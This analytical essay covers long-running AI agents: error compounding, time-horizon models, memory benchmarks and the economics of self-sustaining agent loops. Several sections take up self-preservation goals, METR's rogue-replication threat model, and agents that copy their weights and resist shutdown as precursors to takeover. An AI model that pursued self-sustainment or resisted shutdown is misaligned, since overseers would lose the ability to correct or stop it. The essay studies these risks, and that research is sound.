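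A store is therefore sufficient for a decision if the right decision is the same after any two histories that leave the same store. It doesn't have to contain everything that happened. Someone who takes over a game of chess needs to know where the pieces are, whose turn it is, and a few other facts, such as whether a king has already moved and so can't castle. She doesn't need to know why the previous player moved a bishop. But someone who takes over a software project often needs to know the reasons for earlier choices.

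A session can also fail to find a fact in the store, as when the memory-scoring formula ranked the note about the registers third and only two notes fit. Or it can find the note but not act on it, perhaps because the 1907 rule looks so much like a bug that the model treats the note as mistaken. Trusting every note would be no better, since notes can be wrong or out of date. If a note names the register file, the next session can check the claim instead of accepting or rejecting it blindly.

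### How small errors add up

Suppose a plan has *n* steps, all of them must succeed, and each succeeds with probability *p* provided that the earlier ones did. The chance of completing the plan is then *pⁿ*, which falls quickly:

| Success per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

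An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time would finish a plan of 1,000 steps only about 37% of the time. To have the same chance of finishing a plan ten times as long, it would need an error rate ten times lower.

Handoffs between sessions add more chances to fail. An agent that completes each session correctly 98% of the time gets through 30 sessions about 55% of the time. If each session is followed by a handoff that works 99% of the time, the chance that a session and its handoff both succeed is 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.9702, and the chance that all 30 do is 0.9702³⁰, or about 40%. If a check after each handoff catches and repairs nine failures in ten, the failure rate per session drops from 2.98% to 0.298%, and the agent completes the plan about 91% of the time without a better model or better notes.

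These figures depend on three assumptions, each of which can be wrong: one uncorrected failure ruins the plan, the risk stays the same throughout, and the check is equally good at catching every kind of failure.

An agent can recover from many errors. Losing the line "Task 2 done", for example, would have delayed the library agent by only about twenty minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) found, from transcripts of failed runs, that newer models were much better than a late-2023 version of GPT-4 at adapting to their mistakes instead of repeating actions that hadn't worked. The simple formula underestimates the chance of success for an agent that recovers well.

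The risk can also change during a project. It may rise, because a model tends to make more mistakes when its earlier ones are in its context. Failures may also share a cause. Suppose an agent misunderstands the instructions in 2% of projects, spoils every session of those projects, and makes no other errors. Its average success rate per session is 98%, and it completes 98% of its 30-session projects. If sessions failed independently at the same rate, it would complete only 55%.

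A shared cause does more harm when it also affects the check. If the model that wrote the code also reviews it, it may misread the instructions the same way both times and miss the error. If the check catches 90% of one half of the failures and none of the other half, the chance of completing all 30 sessions drops from 91% to about 61%. An outside check, such as a test suite, is less prone to this problem, but any check can also lead to a change in something that was already right. For example, a reviewer who didn't know about the birth registers would probably report the 1907 rule as a bug.

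### The half-life model

It is hard to apply this arithmetic to real work because nobody knows how many steps a task has. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used time instead. In Ord's model, an agent has a constant risk of failing for each minute that a skilled person would need for the task, so that

success = 2^(−t/T)

where *t* is the length of the task in human working time and *T* is the agent's half-life, the length of task it completes half the time. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. This is the pattern to expect if a task is a chain of subtasks and failing any of them ends the attempt. It doesn't matter whether one thinks of the task as a single hour or as six ten-minute pieces.

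The model explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. The model also predicts how much shorter tasks must be for the agent to be more reliable. Setting success to 0.8 gives

t = T × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32 T

so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon should be about a seventieth.

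Ord compared the model with METR's results on a suite of 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering. It fitted about as well as METR's curve, although it has one adjustable number and METR's has two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, from which Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR estimated 15. But across models, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, while Ord's model predicts about three times. The human results didn't fit well either. People completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, which implies a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but they managed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the figures may mix people of different abilities.

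### Testing the model on Claude Opus 4.5

Claude Opus 4.5 is a harder test for Ord's model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that it had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes (289 minutes) on METR's original suite. From that figure, Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but the measured value was 27 minutes. With a half-life of 289 minutes, the agent should fail about 6% of 27-minute tasks, but METR estimates that it fails 20%.

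Some of this gap may be noise. METR estimates both horizons from a curve that it fits to successes and failures on tasks of many lengths. Its original suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more (METR, 2026), so the upper part of the curve was based on little data. (The next version of the suite had 31.) But the error would have to be large to reconcile the data with the model, because an 80% horizon of 27 minutes implies a half-life of only 84 minutes. Newer AI models may not give a cleaner test. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

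If the gap is real, a single half-life can't describe how Opus 4.5 performs across the whole suite. One possible reason is that an agent's risk of failure falls as it gets further into a task. Ord came to this view in February 2026, after another researcher refitted METR's data with a *Weibull curve*:

success = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ)

Here *s* sets the timescale and *k* sets how the risk changes during the task. The risk is constant if *k* is 1, falls if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord reports that *k* was below 1 for every AI model, typically about 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people.

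With *k* at 0.6, a 50% horizon of 289 minutes implies an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes. That is much closer to 27 than 93 is, but still too high. Ord had expected Opus 4.5's *k* to be closer to the human value, which would have explained the gap, and was puzzled when the estimate was similar to those for other models. The choice of curve matters even more at high reliability. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, but its 99% horizons are about 20 times longer, so Ord considers those horizons very uncertain.

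The other possibility is that the risk is constant within each task, but some tasks are much harder for the agent than others of the same length. For example, suppose the agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on two-fifths of tasks and 18 hours on the rest. It then completes about 80% of tasks that take a person 27 minutes and 50% of those that take 289 minutes, which matches the results for Opus 4.5. At short lengths, most failures come from the hard tasks. By 289 minutes, the agent fails nearly all the hard tasks, so any further drop in the overall success rate comes from the easier ones, where the risk is low. This makes the risk seem to decline over time even though it stays constant during each task.

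Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that it applies widely. When the 80% horizon on METR's type of curve is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, the same curve can come from tasks in which the risk falls, stays constant or rises. The ratio for Opus 4.5 is about 0.09, so the gap between its two horizons isn't enough on its own to tell which is happening.

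Running each task more than once can show how much tasks differ in difficulty, which makes it possible to estimate how the risk changes within a task. In the example with two kinds of task, the agent completes half of the 289-minute tasks on a single run. If it tries each one twice, it succeeds both times on about 41% of them, because it keeps succeeding at the same easy ones. If all tasks of that length were equally hard, it would succeed both times on only 25%.

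Zhao applied this method to METR's published runs and found no clear evidence of falling risk in any model. For the five strongest models on the original suite, including Opus 4.5, the estimates suggested that risk rises. This is the opposite of Ord's revised view, although both analyses use METR's data. On the newer suite, the finding disappeared when Zhao kept only tasks whose length was measured by timing people, not estimated. The method assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that a long task is like a short one continued. If long tasks are harder per minute, the risk would seem to rise even if the agent made no more mistakes late in a task than early on. Zhao proposes to test this by giving agents the same task cut off at several lengths. AI assistants did much of the mathematical work, and Zhao reports having checked the proofs personally.

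The answer would affect how people supervise long jobs. An agent that has got through the first day deserves more trust on the second if the risk falls over time, and more checking if it rises. But if the risk instead differs between tasks, an agent that fails a job once will probably fail it again, and the owner would do better to give the job to someone else than to restart it.

### A million steps without an error

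Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that compounding errors don't always prevent a language model from finishing a very long task. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *D* disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. Earlier tests had asked leading models to write out the entire solution, and success fell to zero beyond five or six disks.

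Meyerson and colleagues used a separate model call for each move. Each call received the strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and had to return the next move and the resulting position. This input meets the sufficiency condition almost perfectly. The standard strategy alternates between moving the smallest disk and making the only legal move that doesn't involve it, so the only history a call needs is which kind of move came last. There are more than a million handoffs, but each has to carry only a few dozen numbers.

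Splitting the task isn't enough by itself, because a model that is right 99.9% of the time would have practically no chance of making a million correct moves in a row. The harness therefore asked for each move several times, until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability *p*, and in the worst case all its wrong answers are the same, the right answer wins with probability

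1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If *p* is 99.9%, requiring a two-vote lead gives about a 35% chance of solving the whole puzzle without an error, and requiring a three-vote lead raises that chance to 99.9%. The calls vote on the new position as well as the move, so one call's mistake rarely reaches the next call.

The required lead increases with the logarithm of the number of steps *s*, so the total cost grows in proportion to *s* ln *s*, only a little faster than the length of the task. If each step is 99.9% accurate, a lead of four votes would be enough for a puzzle of a billion moves. But this depends on each call handling only a small piece of the task. If each call had to produce 10,000 moves, only about one answer in 22,000 would be entirely correct, and the harness would need several such answers to win each vote.

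Voting works only if the model's errors are mostly independent. If a prompt makes the wrong answer more likely than the right one, extra votes make the wrong result more certain. Meyerson and colleagues found that answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones, and that bad formatting was also a sign of faulty reasoning. The harness discarded both kinds of answer instead of repairing them, which reduced the number of steps where the first two votes were both wrong. Using GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, and requiring a lead of three votes, the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly, though one move took 18 rounds of voting.

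*LEAD* (2026) includes a similar design, with single-step calls, among its baselines for the Towers of Hanoi and a puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places. It notes that discarding the history stops errors from building up in the context. But a call given only the current position can't detect whether an earlier call got that position wrong. A misplaced disk can still form a legal position, and later calls will continue from it.

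Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program can solve the Towers of Hanoi. They chose the puzzle to test whether models can follow a plan for a very long time, and they supplied the plan. They also knew what counted as a step and the right answer to each one, so they could measure the model's error rate on a sample of moves, choose *k* before the full run, and confirm at the end that there were no mistakes. Votes were easy to count because correct answers to the same step are identical, which is almost never true of two good paragraphs of a report or two good versions of a date parser. The researchers suggest using a model to judge whether different answers mean the same thing, but that judge can make mistakes too. They describe promising early results on multiplying large numbers, where agents also had to work out how to split the problem, and they leave open which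 important tasks can't be divided this way.

Voting also can't supply a fact that is missing from the store. Suppose the company ran session 3 of the library job a hundred times without the note about the birth registers. Most runs would probably change the 1907 rule, and the change would win the vote by a wide margin.

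## What a loop would need in order to keep itself going

Calculations about long plans assume that somebody keeps calling the model and paying for the calls. A self-sustaining loop can't rely on that. It needs at least six things at once, and losing any one of them stops it.

### Six conditions

The menu agent from earlier, which translates menus for restaurants and pays its bills from the proceeds, has to arrange its own next run. Each session must leave behind a timer, a queued job or an open channel for incoming email. If one session doesn't, the loop ends, even if there is money in the account and every file is intact. Nobody gets an error message, because from the outside an agent that will never run again looks the same as one that is waiting.

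The harness also has to load the agent's state, undamaged, into the next session. The menu agent's store holds its customer list, unpaid invoices, login details and the date its server rental lapses. If the disk fails and there is no backup, the timer may still fire and the model may still respond, but the new session has no record of any customers and no way to collect what they owe. Much the same happens if the files survive but the harness loads the wrong ones.

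Something must also lead each session to keep the loop going. This might be a goal, such as keeping the business running, or only a habit, such as following an instruction to set the next timer before finishing. Without either, an agent can translate a menu correctly, conclude that the job is done and stop. Some instructions discourage the agent from continuing. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenClaw's default instructions told the agent that it had no independent goals and should not pursue self-preservation. The researchers removed that clause for their own trial.

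The loop needs income or a reserve, because every model call and every day of server time costs money, and suppliers cut off customers who don't pay. It also needs access to a machine and a model, which even paying customers can lose, for example when a host closes an account or a company retires a model. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes a design for agents that trade on their own behalf, in which hardware and energy form the bottom layer because an agent can't run without them, however much money it holds.

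Finally, a loop needs a way to repair or replace what breaks. Suppose the menu agent has a 1% chance each day of a fault that would stop it permanently unless fixed. With no repairs, its chance of lasting a year is 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 3%. If it can repair 90% of these faults, the chance rises to about 69%. A larger bank balance wouldn't change either figure unless the agent could use the money to get the fault fixed.

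In an ordinary product, people and companies supply the machine, the model, the money, the repairs and usually the goal. The agent contributes at most some of its own notes and timers. Even in OpenLife, where the agents were supposed to earn enough to cover their own costs, people opened the accounts, repaired failures and ended up paying an allowance.

### Four levels and the break-even condition

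Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) arrange similar conditions into four levels of independence in *Self-Sovereign Agent*. They define a self-sovereign agent as one that sustains its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources without needing human involvement.

| Level | What the agent can do | What can still end it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use tools and carry out long tasks | The sponsor stops the program or withdraws the passwords |
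| 2 | Hold and spend money, and earn at least its running costs | The host or an account provider cuts it off |
| 3 | Continue on other machines if it loses one | Markets or rules change and its methods stop working |
| 4 | Change its own methods and code, and test the changes | No single company or person can easily stop it |

The commercial products described earlier are all at Level 1. Level 2 begins at the *break-even condition*, which compares expected revenue with running costs over a chosen period, such as a week:

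E[R] ≥ inference + tools + cloud + transactions + retries

Inference is the cost of model calls, tools are paid outside services, cloud is servers and storage, and transactions are payment fees. Retries are the money spent on failed attempts, and they can cost more than everything else combined. If an attempt at a menu costs 50 cents and only one attempt in four is good enough to sell, each sale costs $2, of which $1.50 is retries. The agent also has to identify the good attempt, and the formula has no separate term for checking. If the agent has to hire a person to check its work, that could easily cost more than the model calls.

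Qu and colleagues mention two figures that show how small the margin between earnings and running costs can be. According to a LinkedIn post, an agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 within a week. Running a cheap model costs about a dollar an hour in some configurations. An agent that ran at that price all week would spend $168 and have $32 left for any other costs. The $200 is also one person's account of one week, whereas E[R] is an average over good and bad weeks.

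Qu and colleagues accept that agents currently cost too much and earn too little to support themselves, and that this helps explain why no fully self-sovereign agent exists. But they argue that an agent could support itself by working in one narrow trade and making money only in some periods, as long as it had enough savings to last through the others.

### How long the money lasts

If an agent loses the same amount every day, its balance after *d* days is its reserve minus *d* times the daily loss. Setting the balance to zero gives the *runway*, the number of days until the money is gone:

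runway = reserve / (daily costs − daily income)

Waking up can be an agent's largest cost. At 3 cents per wake-up, an agent that wakes every five minutes, or 288 times a day, spends $8.64 a day before doing any work. One that wakes every hour spends $0.72. Early in OpenLife, a five-minute heartbeat woke an agent dozens of times a night at a few cents each. Most of its daily budget went on waking up and going back to sleep until the researchers lengthened the interval.

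Suppose the menu agent has $100 in reserve and spends another $1.36 a day on translation and its server. Its total costs are then $10.00 a day with a five-minute heartbeat and $2.08 with an hourly one.

| Daily income | Runway, waking every five minutes | Runway, waking every hour |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10 days | 48 days |
| $1 | 11 days | 93 days |
| $2 | 12.5 days | 1,250 days |
| $5 | 20 days | No limit, gains $2.92 a day |
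| $9 | 100 days | No limit, gains $6.92 a day |
| $10 | No limit, breaks even | No limit, gains $7.92 a day |

Each extra dollar of income adds more runway as the agent gets closer to breaking even. For the agent that wakes every five minutes, the first $5 a day adds 10 days of runway and the next $4 adds 80. Switching to the hourly heartbeat helps as much as earning another $7.92 a day, if customers will wait. A restaurant that needs tonight's menu in half an hour will go elsewhere, so a slower heartbeat can also reduce income.

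The table uses the same income for every day, but real income varies, and an agent that covers its costs on average can still run out of money during a bad stretch. Suppose it ends each day either a dollar up or a dollar down. If both are equally likely, it breaks even on average but is certain to go broke eventually, however large its reserve (this is called gambler's ruin). If it gains a dollar on 55% of days instead, the chance that it ever goes broke is (0.45/0.55)ⁿ, where *n* is its reserve in dollars. That is about 13% with $10 and 2% with $20.

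So breaking even is necessary in the long run but not sufficient. The agent also needs a margin above its costs and a reserve large enough to cover bad luck. Even these figures are optimistic, because they are calculated as if each day's result were independent of the others. If a payment company withholds a month's receipts, the agent has thirty bad days in a row.

### Why a funded agent still depends on other people

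A Level 2 agent runs on a particular host or through an account tied to somebody's identity. Whoever controls the host or account can shut the agent off within a minute, however much money it has. Qu and colleagues call this dependence the choke point of Level 2.

Xu describes the same dependence from the legal side. An agent has no legal status, so a person has to hold the identity, bank account or cryptographic keys it uses. Setting up a company for the agent doesn't remove the dependence, because the company has human directors or beneficiaries. Xu proposes that agents use digital identities and payment systems that don't require government documents, and buy computing directly from hardware owners. This would change who can hold the money, but it wouldn't oblige hardware owners to keep serving the agent or AI companies to keep selling it model calls.

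At Level 3, the agent can survive the loss of one machine because other copies keep running. For this level, Qu and colleagues require that new copies start faster than other people shut copies down. Like the break-even condition, this compares averages. Even if each copy starts new ones at twice the rate at which copies disappear, a line that begins with a single copy dies out half the time. Copies that share a wallet or model provider can also all stop at once.

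Qu and colleagues argue that central control by cloud companies and governments can make such agents rarer but can't prevent them altogether. This is a fairly weak claim, because it could be true even if every such agent failed within a week.

METR, which described *rogue replication* as a threat in 2024, assumes that other people will try to stop the agent. Its later report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max defines rogue replication as the ability of AI agents to acquire and maintain the resources they need to operate independently of humans, and to keep others from shutting them down. An agent that could support itself with money from willing customers would not meet this definition unless it could also resist shutdown. METR treats rogue replication as one of two main precursors to a serious risk of AI takeover.

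Some of the barriers already look weak. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that models can set up cloud servers, write code that spreads itself and, where security is simple, copy their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). METR thinks the strong barrier is staying reliable while others try to stop the agent. An agent opposed by police and fraud investigators would have to carry out much more complex operations than current tests involve, with far fewer mistakes.

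METR concluded that rogue replication was very unlikely in the period up to April 2026. It inferred this from software tasks rather than by observing agents trying to keep themselves running. It extended the trend in time horizons under aggressive assumptions, projected a horizon of at most 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026 at a 50% success rate, and judged this too short for rogue replication. *The AI Risk Spectrum* attributes to METR an estimate that replication would take a horizon of weeks. METR also allowed for the gap between tests and ordinary life, where agents that could solve hour-long programming problems still made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. OpenAI had to approve the report before METR could publish it.

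That forecast has expired. In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of at least 16 hours, which is above the April figure, although the forecast covered only OpenAI's models. Sixteen hours is still far short of weeks, and METR considers its measurements unreliable beyond 16 hours, so they can't show how much of the gap remains. *The AI Risk Spectrum* suggested the remaining barriers could be overcome within a few generations of models. In April 2026 Qu and colleagues called self-sovereign agents a near-term possibility, but they too regarded reliability over long periods as a central bottleneck.

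### Self-maintenance in artificial life

Researchers in artificial life, who try to reproduce lifelike behaviour in software and machines, are interested in whether an agent survives because of what it does. Masumori and colleagues trace the idea back through *autopoiesis*, a theory by the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela that describes a living thing as a set of processes that keeps producing itself. They take from this tradition the principle that an agent has lifelike autonomy if its own activity contributes to its continued existence. An agent can meet this condition to varying degrees.

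Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply a stricter test with three conditions, all of which a bacterium swimming towards sugar meets. *Individuality* means that a system produces and maintains itself, as the bacterium does by making its own membrane and internal chemistry. *Normativity* means that things are good or bad for the system because of what it is. Sugar keeps the bacterium going and poison breaks it down, whatever anyone else thinks. *Interactional asymmetry* means that the system is the source of its own behaviour, as the bacterium is when it changes course instead of drifting with the current.

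Barandiaran and Almendros argue that a language model fails the first two conditions because people build and maintain it, its standards come from its training, and acting badly does not put it in danger of breaking down. But they accept that it can partly meet the asymmetry condition, because the software around an agent feeds the model's output back to it, so the model shapes its own later inputs.

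*From Text to Life* (2024) notes that on a permissive reading most language-model agents are already autonomous, because they have some control over how they act. That reading would probably also include an agent that sorts a shop's email every night, so it doesn't distinguish a self-sustaining loop from one that an operator runs.

Some designers try to give an agent a stake in its own survival by charging it for existing. OpenLife subtracts the cost of each call from a budget and treats an empty budget as death. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes an agent on a blockchain (a shared public ledger). The agent pays a fee in every cycle and can't complete the cycle if its balance is below a minimum. The paper calls the fee a metabolic cost and acknowledges that the agent does not yet earn enough to support itself.

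Critics could object that the designers invented these charges and can cancel them, whereas nobody can remove a bacterium's need for sugar. This objection is weaker for the menu agent's server bill, because the hosting company will cut the agent off if the bill isn't paid. But unlike a bacterium that has starved to death, an agent that runs out of money can resume a year later if its files survive and somebody pays the bill.

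The three accounts classify the menu agent differently. Qu and colleagues would place it at Level 2. They assume that developers set the goals at every level, so it doesn't matter that a developer chose this agent's goal. The agent doesn't meet METR's definition because it can't defend its resources against anyone who wants to shut it down. Barandiaran and Almendros would not consider it an autonomous agent, even if it could copy itself to other machines. Their bacterium qualifies as one without dividing, whereas Qu and colleagues require a Level 3 agent to be able to start again elsewhere.

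The sources also disagree about outside help. Masumori and colleagues regard an agent's reliance on platforms, other agents and human oversight as part of how it persists, much as an animal relies on its surroundings. Qu and colleagues and METR don't yet consider an agent independent if it needs people's continued cooperation.

### Whether a loop has to want to survive

An agent could persist without wanting to, just as a nightly backup script can run for ten years. Suppose the menu agent's instructions end with "Before you finish, set the next timer and pay any bill due this week." Each session follows the instruction, so the loop continues even though no session has considered whether it should. People can provide whatever else the loop needs. For example, an owner who is fond of her assistant renews the subscription, and a customer who likes the menus sends more work.

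Selection can also make such loops look determined to survive. If a thousand people launch agents with slightly different instructions, the agents still running a year later will mostly be those whose instructions happened to keep the server rental paid. According to Xu, machines have no drive to survive but could still pay for their own computing from what they earn.

Barandiaran and Almendros give habits an even larger role, describing a person's identity as a self-sustaining network of habits. But in their account, the network also gives rise to the person's own standards and goals, which an instruction to set a timer doesn't do. For example, a philosopher who writes every day comes to care about writing well.

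Habit keeps a loop going only while conditions stay as expected. The menu agent's instruction covers paying the bill, but not what to do when the payment bounces or the host triples its price. To keep running in such cases, the agent has to notice the threat, compare its options and change what it does, which is goal-directed effort whether or not the agent feels anything. Masumori and colleagues observed that a model that competently solves a problem given to it as a task is markedly worse at finding and solving problems whose solutions would help it persist. If so, present agents are weakest in the situations their habits don't cover.

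But an agent can make this effort without aiming to survive. If the payment company introduces a new form, an agent whose only goal is to translate menus will still try to fill it in, because it needs to be paid to go on translating. If restaurants stop buying translations, that agent will keep offering them until the money is gone, whereas an agent whose goal is to keep itself going could switch to translating something else. This second goal could itself be a line of text, since Qu and colleagues give long-term survival as an example of an objective that a developer might set.

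The by-product becomes less dependable as resistance grows. A price rise doesn't adapt to the agent's response, but a person trying to shut the agent down does, and will look for whatever its habits don't cover. If this is right, telling an agent to keep going should make little difference to how long it lasts in quiet conditions, and more after a disruption nobody prepared it for.

Someone else can also keep a loop going. If the menu agent's host closes down and a loyal customer moves the files to a new server, the agent carries on with its notes and customers. But the customer noticed and solved the problem, so the loop has not sustained itself. Barandiaran and Almendros make a similar point about a patient in a nurse's care. The nurse performs the actions, even though they serve the patient's own needs and goals.

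## Experiments that compare agents with and without stored state

An agent can keep running, preserve its files and pay its bills without its stored state improving its work. To test whether stored state helps, researchers give the same model the same job and change only the memory. The result depends on whether the comparison agent gets nothing from earlier sessions, a compressed history or the complete transcript. An agent with a store may easily outperform one with no history but not one with the complete transcript.

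### Files compared with compressed histories

In *InfiAgent*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a list of 80 academic papers and asked for a short summary and a relevance score for each, a job of several hundred steps. Their agent keeps its plans, notes and results in files. At each step the harness builds the prompt from a snapshot of those files and roughly the last ten actions, so the prompt stays about the same length however long the job lasts. For comparison, the researchers replaced the file-based state with a compressed version of the agent's history. They counted the papers whose summaries went beyond the title.

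| Model | Papers covered with files: average (range) | Papers covered with compressed history: average (range) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.1 (15–80) | 3.2 (1–7) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80 (80–80) | 21.1 (20–25) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 (80–80) | 27.7 (11–77) |

Coverage fell steeply for all three models. Yu and colleagues also report that results varied more from run to run without the files, which is true of Gemini and Claude, but GPT-OSS-20B became more consistent because it did badly every time. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, averaged 29.1 papers with the same Claude model, though commercial products may deliberately stop early to save time and money.

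The gaps are too large to be noise, but the task is unusually well suited to keeping state in files. No paper on the list depends on any other, so the agent mainly has to know which papers it has finished, and an 80-line checklist is enough to record that. The researchers also didn't measure the quality of the summaries, so an agent that misunderstood all 80 papers could still have scored 80.

### Facts that stop affecting decisions

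An agent can also make a mistake while the fact it needs is still in its context window. It might read a requirement at the start of a job and break it an hour later while fixing an unrelated bug. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Remember When It Matters*, use the term *behavioural state decay* for cases where a requirement, a failed attempt or a diagnosis no longer influences what the agent does next, whether or not the text is still in the context window.

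Their remedy is a second model that monitors the first. After each step, it updates a bank of facts and past attempts, then either writes a short reminder for the next call or adds nothing. In one simulated airline case, a customer claimed to have Gold status, but the records showed an ordinary membership. The agent paid compensation based on the customer's claim when it ran without the second model, but when the second model was present, the agent received a reminder to rely on the records.

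Wu and colleagues compared agents with and without stored state on 85 command-line jobs from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 278 customer-service conversations from τ²-Bench. With stored state, Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate rose from 37.6% to 45.9% on the command-line jobs, a gain of seven jobs, and from 55.0% to 61.8% on the conversations. The stronger Claude Opus 4.6 gained about 2.5 percentage points on each benchmark.

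This comparison confounds memory with advice from a stronger model, because Opus 4.6 wrote the reminders for Sonnet. One test of this on τ²-Bench removed the memory bank and let the adviser work only from recent messages. The agent then passed 60.8% of conversations, compared with 61.2% for the full system in that set of runs. On average, then, advice without the bank produced nearly the whole gain. The bank did seem to help in airline cases, where the pass rate was 78% with it and 62% without it, but in telecom cases the agent did better without it (67% versus 58%).

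Another of their comparisons is better evidence for memory itself. Mem0, a widely used memory system, also reached 60.8% by searching its stored records and returning the ten best matches, with no adviser deciding when to interrupt. Showing the agent the entire bank at every step scored lower, at 58.6%, so it helps to be selective. A poor adviser can make an agent perform worse. When an untrained 27-billion-parameter model maintained the bank and wrote the reminders for another agent, that agent's average score on a set of terminal tasks fell from 0.709 to 0.693. After training, the same adviser raised it to 0.734.

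### Recalling a fact and acting on it

Many tests of memory measure only recall. Researchers give an agent a long conversation and ask questions about it, such as where one of the speakers worked, so the agent knows what to look for. In real work, the agent usually gets no such question. Suppose an agent buys a compact soundbar in one session, and in the next its user wants a wall mount for the television. The instructions say that compact soundbars go with hinged mounts, not flat ones. The agent has to realise that the earlier purchase matters, recall it, apply the rule and choose a mount.

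*MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 701 tasks that average about seven subtasks each. Each subtask is a separate session, and later subtasks depend on earlier ones. The agents buy sets of compatible products, plan group trips in which one traveller wants a better hotel than another's, narrow a web search one condition at a time, and prove chains of results taken from mathematics and physics papers.

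*Leto* (Chen and Paracha, 2026) reports both kinds of test and includes an agent that received nothing from earlier sessions. That agent answered 5% of questions correctly on LoCoMo, a recall benchmark, compared with 75% for an agent that could search the raw conversation. Memory made far less difference on MemoryArena. The MemoryArena figures below are averages across five types of task, weighted equally.

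| What the agent received from earlier sessions | MemoryArena success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.6% |
| The complete transcript | 14.8% |
| Passages found by searching the raw text | 16.2% |
| Leto | 18.3% |
| Letta, which grew out of MemGPT | 18.0% |
| Mem0 | 14.8% |
| Hindsight | 11.5% |
| Zep | 10.8% |
| LangMem | 9.4% |
| Memobase | 6.8% |

Chen and Paracha work for DigitalOcean, the company that built Leto, so its narrow lead over Letta deserves little weight. The averages are also fragile. Physics has only 20 tasks but counts for a fifth of the total, so one task moves the average by a full point. The results for later subtasks are more persuasive. On the first of six purchases, Leto was 1.3 points ahead of the agent with no memory. There was nothing to remember yet, so this difference roughly indicates the noise. By the sixth purchase the lead was 7.3 points, and by the eighth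 question in a web search it was about 14. If the store causes the improvement, the lead should grow with the amount of relevant history, as it does here.

A memory system can also retrieve the right facts without helping the agent complete more tasks. In PERMA, a benchmark of personalised tasks, Letta scored highest on how well the retrieved text matched the user's real preferences when a task drew on several areas of life. But the agent completed 55% of those tasks with Letta, compared with 61% with no memory.

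He et al. gave agents almost perfect memory: the correct results of all earlier subtasks and a concise account of how to reach them. Scores rose by only 1.6 points in shopping, 5 in travel and search, and 16 in mathematics. Missing information therefore explains some of the failures, but many agents fail even when they have the information they need.

Memory makes a difference only when the model is capable enough. *Harness the Memory* (2026) ran the MemoryArena travel tasks with Qwen3-8B, a small model. With every type of memory, the model earned between 2.6% and 4.0% of the available partial credit. It scored 3.8% with the benchmark's standard keyword search, whereas He and colleagues got 45% from keyword search with GPT-5-mini.

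Other benchmarks make later sessions depend on earlier ones. In *Momento* (2026), agents must base decisions on previous sessions, and in *WorldMemArena* (2026), which includes images, the simulated world changes from one session to the next. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) treats such tests as a different challenge from reading a long document, because the agent depends on what the memory system saved and retrieved.

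### Linked records compared with the complete transcript

*FlowState* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids the adviser problem by having a single model do the work and keep its own records. As it works, the agent writes short entries for the user's requirements, the facts it finds and its decisions. The entries link to one another and to the original tool output. At the next request, the agent sees an index of one-line summaries and opens the entries it needs. The comparison agent uses the same model but receives the complete transcript.

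Li and colleagues illustrate the idea with a hotel booking. A user books hotel A for $200 and plans to switch if hotel B becomes cheaper. Later, B drops to $160, but cancelling A costs $80, so switching would bring the total to $240. Nobody has mentioned the cancellation fee since the booking. A summary might leave it out, a search for the price of B might miss it, and the model might overlook it in a long transcript. FlowState links the booking decision to the fee.

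With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the results on four types of MemoryArena task were as follows:

| Task | Completed with full transcript | Completed with FlowState |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 0 of 150 | 8 of 150 |
| Group travel | 1 of 270 | 2 of 270 |
| Mathematics | 12 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Physics | 11 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

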